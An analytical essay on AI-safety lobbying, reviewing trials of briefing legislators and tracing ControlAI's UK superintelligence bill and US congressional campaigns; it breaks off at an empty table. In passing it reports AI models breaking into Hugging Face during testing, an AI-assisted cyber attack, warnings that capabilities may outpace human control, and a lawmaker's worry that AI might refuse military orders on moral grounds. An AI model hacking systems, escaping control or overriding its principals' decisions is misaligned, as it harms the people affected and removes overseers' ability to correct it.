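García Martínez believes that supporters bring in their colleagues, but this is hard to test by watching who signs after whom. Fong (2020) explains in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* that legislators tend to support proposals that their peers support, but that the same features of a proposal may appeal to each of them separately.

Zelizer got around this by returning to the same house in 2016 and looking at legislators who shared an office suite. Random assignment determined which legislators received a briefing, and therefore whose officemates received one. Over both years, a briefing raised a legislator's own cosponsorship by 4.5 points (standard error 1.9), and a briefing for an officemate raised it by 3.5 points (1.6). When both were briefed on the bill, it rose by 11.8 points (2.9), more than the two effects combined.

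LSE's *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (2019) summarises this as eight officemates convinced for every ten legislators convinced directly. That ratio is uncertain, because the plausible range for the officemate effect runs from almost nothing to nearly 7 points. The effect was 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor of the house and 0.3 on bills that died in committee, which suggests that legislators ask their colleagues' advice mainly when they have to vote. Legislators don't have to vote on a campaign statement, so ControlAI's signatures may be less likely to spread in this way.

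A long list of names may still help. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) describes a trial on Change.org in which researchers gave 400 petitions 5, 23, 41 or 59 visible signatures at the start. The petitions that started with more signatures later attracted somewhat more. But the signers were members of the public, who risk much less by signing than politicians do.

### When the briefer is a lobbyist

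*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four trials with advocates. In the first, in Zelizer's southern state, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in person. In the other three, all in a northern state with full-time legislators, lobbyists for colleges sent information about education funding and asked for a supportive tweet.

| Lobbyist and year | Method | Legislators | Support without lobbying | Support with lobbying | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
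|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, 2016 | Meeting | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Emails | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Emails and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The "without lobbying" column is slightly misleading for the two trials with the college lobbyist. Every legislator in those trials received the request to tweet, and only the research report varied, so they tested the effect of the report, not of being contacted. In 2018 the comparison group received nothing. None of the 96 legislators whom the president emailed tweeted, so his email is unlikely to have persuaded more than about 3 per cent of legislators.

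The veteran's trial is the most relevant to AI campaigns because he met legislators face to face. The caucus staffer gave the same information to a different random group, and support there rose by 4.0 points. Camp and colleagues infer that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate. The trial is weak evidence for this plausible explanation because the staffer's effect had a standard error of 3.1 points. The true effect could have been zero, and chance could explain the gap between the two men. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) covers only the legislators who shared offices and estimates the advocate's effect at 0.7 points, with a standard error of 3.6. Given those figures, the advocate might have done about as well as the staffer did in 2015.

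Camp and colleagues also cite two trials by other researchers. In one, a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill. In the other, lobbyists who took a legislator's staff to dinner raised public support by 12 points, but the same lobbying in the capitol building had no effect. Lobbyists often say that their influence comes from years of acquaintance, which one or two contacts can't reproduce.

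### Constituents' opinions and messages

Voters may have more influence than lobbyists. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion.

Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes and concluded that legislators had shared the results, doubling the total effect. He withdrew the claim in a 2017 correction after other researchers found a coding error. In his more demanding model, the corrected range for the direct effect on votes runs from a fall of 62.5 points to a rise of 17.5. This does not overturn the original result, but it shows how little researchers can learn about influence between colleagues from one vote in one legislature.

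Daniel Bergan ran two trials of messages from constituents to legislators. In New Hampshire, supporters of smoke-free workplaces emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns, reports that an average of three emails raised votes for the policy by 20 percentage points. 50CAN describes the sample as the state's 120 legislators, but New Hampshire's lower house alone has 400 members, so the trial can have covered only some of the state's legislators.

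For *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Richard Cole worked with an anti-bullying group in Michigan. They assigned each of the 148 state legislators to receive 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls from the group's supporters. Legislators who received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reports that the effect didn't depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. The effect also didn't grow with the number of calls, but the groups were too small to rule out that more calls have a larger effect.

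Sending legislators more messages may do harm. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, which draws on a survey of state legislators, finds that higher message volume had a negative effect on less prominent issues. Groups can now send ten thousand emails for about the price of a hundred, so legislators learn little from the number they receive.

Frightening messages can also make it harder to recruit constituents. 50CAN describes an experiment with 101,451 people on an environmental group's email list. Warnings that climate change threatened their food or health moved opinion towards the group's position, but cut signatures on its petition by 15 and 13 per cent. Warnings about extinction from AI might have the same effect, and a campaign could test that on its own mailing list far more easily than it could run a trial on legislators.

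### Donors, mayors and the status quo

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied who gets a meeting. According to their brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, they worked with a group that sought meetings between its members and 191 congressional offices to build support for an environmental bill. All the members were political donors, mostly small ones, but each request described them, at random, as either donors or constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would meet donors. The trial measured access, so it can't show whether the donors then changed anyone's mind.

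In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This is one of the few trials to follow a briefing all the way to a change in government practice. It could do so because a mayor can order the letters alone, at little cost and with hardly any opposition, whereas an MP who wants AI developers to hold a licence needs several hundred colleagues to agree.

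Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), and on about six in ten of them policy stayed the same. *Writing Your Representatives* notes the book's other main finding, that neither lobbying budgets nor campaign donations predicted who would win. Baumgartner and his colleagues doubt that money is useless. They suspect that spending on opposing sides cancels out, or that rich and poor groups often work in the same coalition.

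This is discouraging for AI campaigners seeking a new law, because their opponents win if nothing happens. Once a law exists, the same inertia helps protect it.

### Two theories of what lobbying does

Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them because lobbying is a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues and has limited time and staff. A lobbyist provides research, drafting and political intelligence on one of those issues, so each hour the legislator spends on it achieves more. The legislator then does more about that issue without changing their mind.

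A hypothetical MP already worries about superintelligence and has eight spare hours this month. Drafting an amendment herself would take 20 hours, so she does nothing. But if a campaign's lawyers write the text and she needs only five hours to check it, she tables it. A colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary would not spend five hours checking it.

On the rival view, lobbying persuades legislators by giving them information that changes their beliefs about a policy. Busy legislators cannot check every claim, so they discount claims from people whose aims differ from their own. Camp and colleagues note that a standard model of this kind predicts that a lobbyist whose goals seem extreme will have almost no effect.

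If lobbying is a subsidy, it will lead existing allies to make more speeches, ask more questions and propose more amendments, but it will not move sceptics. If lobbying is persuasion, undecided legislators will start to sign and vote differently.

Zelizer's main result fits both the subsidy and persuasion theories. The legislators who responded were mostly those inclined to agree, as the subsidy theory predicts, but they are also the ones most likely to trust the briefing. The drafting error is better evidence for persuasion, because learning that a bill has a flaw should make a legislator abandon it, while free help should not. The null results of Camp and colleagues are only weak evidence against the subsidy theory, since their trials counted public positions on finished proposals and would have missed any help with drafting.

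ControlAI needs both theories to be partly true. Its briefings are meant to persuade lawmakers who have barely used a chatbot to become signatories, while its help with amendments is a subsidy to the few who already want to act.

### How large an effect a trial can detect

A trial in a single legislature can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A trial meets both standards only if the true effect is at least about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate.

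Take a chamber of 100 members, with 50 in each group, where 10 per cent would sign without a briefing. Suppose the briefings raise this to 32 per cent. The standard error is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 50) ≈ 0.078,

and 2.8 × 0.078 ≈ 0.22. The smallest effect this trial could reliably detect is therefore 22 points, which means that briefings would have to more than triple the number of signatures. In a chamber the size of the House of Commons, with 325 in each group, the threshold falls to about 7.5 points. To detect a 5-point effect, close to the one Zelizer found, researchers would need about 1,360 legislators, or more than two Houses of Commons.

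Zelizer could work with a sample of 76 legislators because each supplied 16 observations, one for each bill. A campaign with a single statement can't collect repeated observations this way. Researchers can also make an estimate more precise by adjusting for party, which predicts many votes.

Small trials that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because an estimate from a small sample often has to exceed the true effect to be statistically significant. This is a reason to treat the 20-point effect in New Hampshire and the 12-point effect in Michigan as upper estimates. *Writing Your Representatives* uses smaller numbers in its model to make a similar allowance.

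### What carries over to AI campaigns

A briefing about superintelligence resembles Zelizer's in some respects. Lawmakers again have few staff and know little about the subject, and signing a statement is about as easy as cosponsoring a bill. A clear, free briefing will probably win some signatures that it otherwise wouldn't get, mostly from lawmakers already inclined to worry about technology or to trust the briefer.

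It is less reasonable to expect the same briefing to win votes for a ban. None of these trials involved a measure that could restrict a large industry or require an agreement with China. One veterans' bill was projected to cost $200,000 a year, which was probably enough to stop it. The legislators who voted for anti-bullying rules after a few calls had little reason to oppose them.

AI is also no longer a quiet issue in Washington, and a few extra messages there are unlikely to stand out. Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* scales up the two Bergan trials and estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress takes about 2 million messages. By that estimate, the 195,000 messages ControlAI has generated would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of doing so. But according to the essay, the form letter on ControlAI's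 website raises concern about AI in general and names no bill, so there may be no vote for it to change. The Bergan trials are a better guide for a campaign on a specific bill in a small state legislature.

The advantage that Camp and colleagues attribute to nonpartisan staff may also apply to briefings on advanced AI. If it does, campaigners could gain more by helping a parliament's own researchers write a balanced briefing than by giving legislators another briefing themselves. They would lose control of the message, and a balanced paper might leave some readers less worried.

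### A trial that an AI campaign could run

A campaign's staff can't meet every legislator at once, so some have to wait. If the campaign invites legislators in random order, those invited last can serve as a comparison group with little extra effort. ControlAI has already written to all British lawmakers, so Westminster is a poor place to start. Several US state legislatures where no AI campaign has begun would be better.

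Suppose the campaign has 1,200 legislators to invite, after setting aside any it must meet immediately, such as the chair of a committee with an AI bill. It randomly splits the legislators in each chamber and party between two groups of 600, so that the groups match on both. It invites the first group immediately and the second six months later. Just before inviting the second group, it counts the signatures from both, including those of legislators who never accepted a meeting.

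If 1 per cent of the later group had signed by then, the trial could detect a rise to about 3.4 per cent in the early group. But if only one in ten lawmakers accepts an invitation, all of the extra signatures have to come from 60 meetings. For the trial to detect an effect, a briefing would have to raise a lawmaker's chance of signing by at least 24 percentage points. The trial would clearly show the effect if ControlAI's conversion rate of 48.5 per cent mostly reflects persuasion, but it would probably miss an effect of 10 points per briefing.

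The campaign could improve its chances of detecting an effect by inviting all 1,200 legislators at once. It could then draw lots among the 120 or so who accept, giving half an early briefing and half a briefing six months later. If 5 per cent of those waiting signed in the meantime, this design could detect an effect of about 17 percentage points. The results would apply only to the kind of legislator who accepts, and some legislators would lose interest while waiting.

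Staff would have to follow the draw even when it was inconvenient, turning down any introduction to a legislator in the later group for six months. If support spread between officemates, it would raise signatures among legislators still waiting and make the briefings look less effective than they were. A dramatic news story would distort the comparison less, because it would reach both groups.

Counting signatures alone would not show whether the briefings changed legislators' minds or helped those who already agreed to act. Before randomly assigning legislators to groups, the campaign should record which of them have already spoken about AI risk. Someone who doesn't know which group each legislator is in should then count their speeches, questions and bills. The campaign should publish this plan in advance so that it can't later choose whichever measure looks best.

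The campaign could use the same meetings to test whether the word "extinction" helps or hurts, with a second random draw deciding which version of the statement each legislator saw. Sixty meetings would be too few. If 40 per cent signed one version and 55 per cent the other, the campaign would need about 340 meetings to detect the difference, more than twice as many as ControlAI held in Britain in its first 16 months.

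## The UK bill to prohibit superintelligence

By January 2026 ControlAI had just over 100 supporters in the British legislatures, and some of them began pressing ministers for a law. Over the next nine months they led two debates in the House of Lords, tabled an amendment to a government bill and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a copy of the official record, he wanted the government to publicly acknowledge that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. ControlAI has the same aims, but the statement it asks lawmakers to sign doesn't mention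 a ban.

Other speakers used similar material. Baroness Foster described AI systems as "grown", the central word in ControlAI's briefings, and Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because peers had already heard them. This suggests that the briefings supplied some of the material for the debate, though peers also had notes from the parliamentary library, and anyone who follows the subject would know the quotations.

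Lord Leong replied that the government preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use", with the medicines regulator dealing with AI in healthcare, the financial regulator with AI in banking, and so on. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong said that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate, and that a single AI bill might miss something.

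Peers disagreed more on 29 January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked about plans for an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records his argument that a country can settle the rules before a technology exists. The Warnock committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one, and wanted the government to consult on a law compelling companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. Lord Markham feared that if the West stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence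 first, since it would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme.

Markham mainly attacked a one-sided halt, which Hunt had not proposed. His point about hiding is more serious, because an international ban would depend on catching cheats. Lord Goldsmith had partly answered this in the first debate, noting that the most advanced systems need scarce chips in massive data centres, which governments could monitor. That answer holds only while building superintelligence takes a lot of hardware.

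### NC12 and the Lords amendments

On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled a new clause, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an "AI security or operational emergency". As lgonza explains, this means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what could cause such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the clause, and at least two had signed ControlAI's statement.

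NC12 would have required little of developers outside an emergency, so an MP could support it without wanting to ban anything. It would also have put superintelligence into British law for the first time. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the clause defined superintelligence as AI that could, on its own, undermine national security, evade human control and destabilise relations between countries.

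The parliamentary session ended before the cyber bill had passed, and the Commons resumed work on it in the next session (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 14th May 2026*, 2026). The bill almost certainly left the Commons without NC12, because by September peers were proposing much the same powers again. Mondaq (2026), which publishes commentary by law firms, describes the Lords amendments as "last resort" powers to shut down data centres or AI systems, which could extend to closing premises.

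The Cabinet Office rejected the Lords amendments. It told BBC News that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the systems. The peers were asking for a power over British data centres, so this is a poor objection, although it is true of models running abroad. Peers can still vote for the amendments, but the government can use its Commons majority to remove them.

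### How Sobel's bill reached the Commons

In December 2025, Sobel argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal. He complained that Labour had promised to regulate advanced AI but had not introduced a bill more than a year after taking office. ControlAI then wrote one with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

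Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes in the main chamber to argue for a new law. One opponent may speak for as long. If the House agrees, the MP presents the bill and names a day for its second reading, when MPs debate its general principles. The slot attracts attention because it comes early in a busy day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's motion straight after an urgent question on the Falkland Islands and ministerial statements on Israel-Palestine and online safety.

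The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays a year for Private Members' Bills, and MPs who won a place in an annual ballot go first. When the time for debate runs out, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows MPs stopping three bills in a row this way, including one on ticket sales. The sponsor can name another Friday, but the bill is usually blocked again. The law firm Pinsent Masons says in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely become law, because they lack time and government support. An earlier Private Member's Bill to regulate AI, which began in the Lords, had its first reading in March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage.

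The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November, but MPs probably did not debate it that day. In *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, Davies (2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. A bill can pass second reading without a debate only if nobody objects. The government opposed this one, so it very likely stalled.

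The bill gave supporters something more specific to endorse. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They urged him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

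By May, 93 members at Westminster had signed ControlAI's milder statement. If everyone who signed the letter came from that group, about three-quarters of the group went on to support a ban. The overlap is unknown, and the letter followed a summer of AI incidents, so it is poor evidence of what briefings alone can do. Still, it shows that dozens of lawmakers were willing to ask explicitly for a ban, which the earlier signatures did not show.

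### What the bill would prohibit

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is the campaign's own draft, and the text before Parliament may differ in places. The definition of superintelligence that lawyers quoted in September is almost identical to the draft's.

The draft bill counts an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Defining superintelligence by what a system could do stops a developer from escaping the law by building an equally dangerous system with less computing power. It also means judges do not have to decide whether a machine is cleverer than a person. But nobody could safely test whether a system meets the definition, so the draft also controls three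 kinds of "precursor".

| Precursor | What it covers | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity designed for AI, plus anything ministers add | Make designated suppliers record who uses it and for what, and make all suppliers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid "material" improvements |
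| Accelerants | AI systems carrying out AI research with little human direction | Make it a crime to pursue this intentionally |

Anyone who intentionally tried to develop superintelligence, or recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18m or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the destruction of its model. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research. Employees who contributed to an offence would also be guilty unless they showed that they hadn't intended to, could not reasonably have known and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it.

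The home secretary would enforce the law. They could order a developer to stop work on a system for up to six months, and renew the order, if the system's hacking or other precursor skills were approaching a level that threatened national security. They could do this even if the developer had broken no rule.

The home secretary would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections, by holding at least two ministerial meetings a year and reporting annually to Parliament. A government could meet this duty without securing an agreement, since British law cannot make the United States or China sign one. Yet the bill depends on this effort to stop development abroad, because it covers only work done in substantial part in the UK. An American company that did all its work in the United States would commit no offence. Until other countries joined, the ban would mainly affect Google DeepMind,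 which is based in London, and the British offices of foreign developers.

### Whether a developer could know in advance

A London company with no interest in superintelligence might train a model to find and fix faults in software. A model that is good at finding faults may also be good at exploiting them, so the company might discover after training that its model can break into computer networks unaided.

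The definition of superintelligence would have been little help to the company beforehand, because developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do. Afterwards, the company could reasonably conclude that a model able to hack an ordinary business could not defeat the British state. But because its work had materially improved a listed skill, a court would still presume that there had been a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else to do so.

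Prosecutors would then have to show that the company had failed to consider that risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. If the company had skipped a required precaution connected with the risk, that would be enough to prove this unless it had evidence to the contrary. If it had taken every precaution, it would have a good defence but could still be convicted, because the court would also have to consider any warnings or test results the company had ignored.

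Much would depend on the word "material", which the draft applies to an improvement if someone with relevant expertise would call it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Ministers could set thresholds, but these would not be conclusive, and experts often disagree about what a test of an AI model proves. It is also unclear what the improvement should be measured against. A company that trains a new model from scratch could compare it with an untrained network, its own previous model or the best model on the market, and the result could depend on which it chose.

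The rule on automated research would be easier to comply with. It applies only if an AI system shapes the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could comply by having a manager sign off on every such stage, but a manager who approves hundreds of proposals a day might not exercise much control.

A developer could therefore know in advance that it was automating research or skipping a precaution, but not reliably whether training a better general-purpose model would expose its staff to prosecution. People facing a life sentence are entitled to a clearer rule, though ControlAI might welcome the uncertainty because companies would stay well away from anything dangerous. Under the draft, most of the clarity would have to come from regulations that ministers have yet to write. The draft also has errors to correct, such as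 the fine for ignoring precautions, which refers to the wrong subsection.

### Why the government refused

The government declined to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but said it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Ministers had taken a similar position for almost a year. In November 2025, Baroness Lloyd said in a written answer that the government took the possibility of superintelligence seriously but that existing rules already covered AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In February, Leong promised to legislate "where necessary", without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth, according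 to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Ministers also worry about losing access to the technology. Leong told peers in January that American companies supply most of the world's frontier AI. He said the government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, partly to secure access to their models. Britain might find such agreements harder to keep if it criminalised building superintelligence, the companies' main ambition.

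Regulating AI at the point of use leaves a large gap. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during OpenAI's own testing, before any hospital or bank had used them, so regulators of those sectors would have had nothing to inspect. AISI is meant to cover this earlier stage. Lloyd told peers that it had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with companies, but companies take part voluntarily. A later Mondaq commentary reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release.

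Ministers had good reasons to refuse this bill. It would do little about American or Chinese systems until other countries joined, and it would leave British developers unsure what was legal. Neither objection applies to a law requiring companies to let AISI test their models, the option Tarassenko had raised in January.

### Pressure from committees and the prime minister's change of tone

Parliamentary committees soon asked for that kind of law. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a single regulator and a new AI bill to address what it described as the scale and seriousness of the threats AI poses to human rights. On 18 November a Commons committee also called for an AI safety law and a regulator.

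The following day the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead the Commons debate that Davies describes. He planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership through the G20. Lake called this debate the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. MPs had already debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where they can't vote, as Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records.

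On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm. He said that attackers using AI tools appeared to have carried out a major cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The department took services offline, but payments continued and investigators had found no evidence that personal data had been stolen. He also read from a letter AISI had sent him that weekend. AISI believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

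LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists what Burnham wanted from the G20. AI should do what people want and let them report when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage those risks. The public should be able to trust the technology, and bad actors should not get hold of it. These aims are close to what Encode and ARI want in the United States, and none of them would stop a company from building superintelligence. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI.

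### How often ministers meet the industry

ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, while technology companies concentrate on ministers. In ministers' official disclosures, lgonza found 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its allies. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or nearly five a week. Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry participants combined and none for ControlAI.

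The disclosures leave out informal contact and meetings with special advisers, so the true total is higher. But technology ministers have ordinary reasons to meet technology companies, and a meeting about a data centre or a training scheme could count as AI-related without touching on safety law. lgonza acknowledges that a meeting is not evidence of undue influence, and that industry's access to ministers is not directly comparable with ControlAI's access to backbenchers. The figures show whose concerns ministers heard most often while they were putting off the legislation Labour had promised, but not whether they would have acted sooner with fewer meetings.

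### How much credit the briefings deserve

The bill is mostly due to the briefings. Both Lords debates and NC12 came before the July breach, and the peers who opened the debates thanked ControlAI for its help. Sobel was calling for a ban seven months before the breach, and ControlAI supplied the text. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree. ControlAI may also have persuaded him. Sobel has written that he joined its coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but has not explained what changed his mind. Without ControlAI, MPs would probably not have had a bill to ban superintelligence, though they would still have discussed AI safety, since PauseAI helped with the Westminster Hall debate in December 2025.

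Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks it took the attack and the AISI letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The timing supports him. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister. In September, Burnham's government refused the bill despite the Hugging Face breach and a letter from more than 70 lawmakers. It became much more alarmed after attackers hit one of its own departments and its own scientists warned about losing control.

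The campaign may still have had some influence on Burnham. Its supporters asked him in September to use the G20 presidency, and in November he said he wanted AI safety at the top of the agenda, though a prime minister about to chair the G20 might have thought of that anyway. He also told MPs that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. He made that appointment before the attack, so someone had already persuaded him by then. If the government drafts its own law and includes the emergency shutdown powers that ministers rejected in September, ControlAI will have a much stronger claim to have changed government policy.

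## Campaigns in the US Congress

Power is spread more widely in the US Congress than in the British Parliament, where ministers control most of the timetable and usually have the votes to defeat a backbencher's bill. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote, and most bills get neither. The majority party in each chamber picks the chairs, and the president can veto any bill that passes both chambers. Campaigners therefore have to persuade more people than in London, because more people can block a bill.

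### Staff, committees and closed meetings

Campaigners who get a meeting in Congress usually see an aide, whereas at Westminster they usually see the parliamentarian, as ControlAI did in 126 of its first 140 British briefings. A member of the US House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, and the aide who covers technology often covers several other subjects too. That aide decides what deserves the member's attention, suggests how to vote and drafts questions for hearings.

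According to Miotti and colleagues, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress in person and more than 90 congressional offices over about five months ending in early 2026, with about one person doing the work. Even if all 18 members came from those offices, ControlAI met the member in only about one office in five. The 18 members were roughly 3 per cent of the 535 voting members of Congress.

With $50m a year, ControlAI would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, who it estimates could meet every member within three to six months. At the pace of the first five months, they would need eight to ten months to see every member in person, and longer if the first 18 members were the easiest to reach. Miotti and his colleagues accept that the team might spend much of its time with staff instead.

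Briefing staff is useful because, on Hall and Deardorff's theory, a campaign can give the most help to an aide who already wants to act, by supplying research and draft text. But an aide can't put a member's name to a bill without the member's agreement, and a total of 90 offices doesn't show how many belonged to members of the committees that handle AI. One meeting with the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee could matter more than 50 with members who have no say until a bill reaches the floor. ControlAI doesn't publish its number of American supporters, so nobody can calculate the rate at which briefings win support, as they can for Britain.

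ControlAI also wants more pressure from constituents. About 2 per cent of its 180,000 email subscribers act when it asks them to contact a lawmaker, and it hopes to have 2 million supporters within a year on the larger budget. If they all lived in the United States and responded at the same rate, each appeal would prompt about 40,000 people to contact a lawmaker, or about 92 per House district. A busy office could easily overlook 92 messages, so ControlAI would concentrate on a few states.

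Other groups reach staff in different ways. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought researchers from 14 universities into a House office building, where aides and Representative Bill Foster tried AI tools that designed new viruses and faked people's voices. MIT runs seminars on AI for senior congressional staff and invited an aide on a science subcommittee (House Ethics Committee, 2026). Camp and colleagues' explanation of their lobbying trials suggests that staff may trust a university more than a campaign.

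Volunteers can download a kit from Alon Torres's website, with a plan for a 30-minute meeting and a printed briefing to leave behind. The kit also includes lessons from "140+ congressional briefings". These are almost certainly García Martínez's 140 briefings, which were for British lawmakers, so American volunteers have reason to be careful about relying on them. Advice on persuading an MP in person may not suit a meeting with an aide, who has to summarise it for the boss.

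### Briefings that members arranged themselves

At the roundtable in April 2026, members of both parties raised a wide range of concerns. According to Representative Min's office, one member asked whether federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and another asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. Representative John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. His worry that AI would impose too much restraint was close to the opposite of ControlAI's concern.

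By September, members were organising briefings on catastrophic risk. On 9 September, the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing the following week, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News confirms that he held the briefing with outside experts. On 15 September he also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation pictured in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Republicans attended too, including Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser.

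Party leaders disagreed about who should brief members. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate Democrats, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a meeting with the heads of AI companies. Members who heard only from executives would probably see the danger differently from those who attended Sanders's briefing.

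Events seem to have done more than campaigners to create this interest. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by the Hindustan Times, called Coxon's warning the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and strongly supports AI regulation, also mainly credits Coxon and the Hugging Face breach. Earlier briefings may have made some offices readier to react. At the April roundtable, for instance, Representative Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran. After the November elections she called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). But the summer's events could also explain her change of emphasis, so it can't show what any briefing achieved.

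### Three bills compared

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their ban on 23 September. It asks far more of developers than the two House bills from July.

| Bill | What it covers | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
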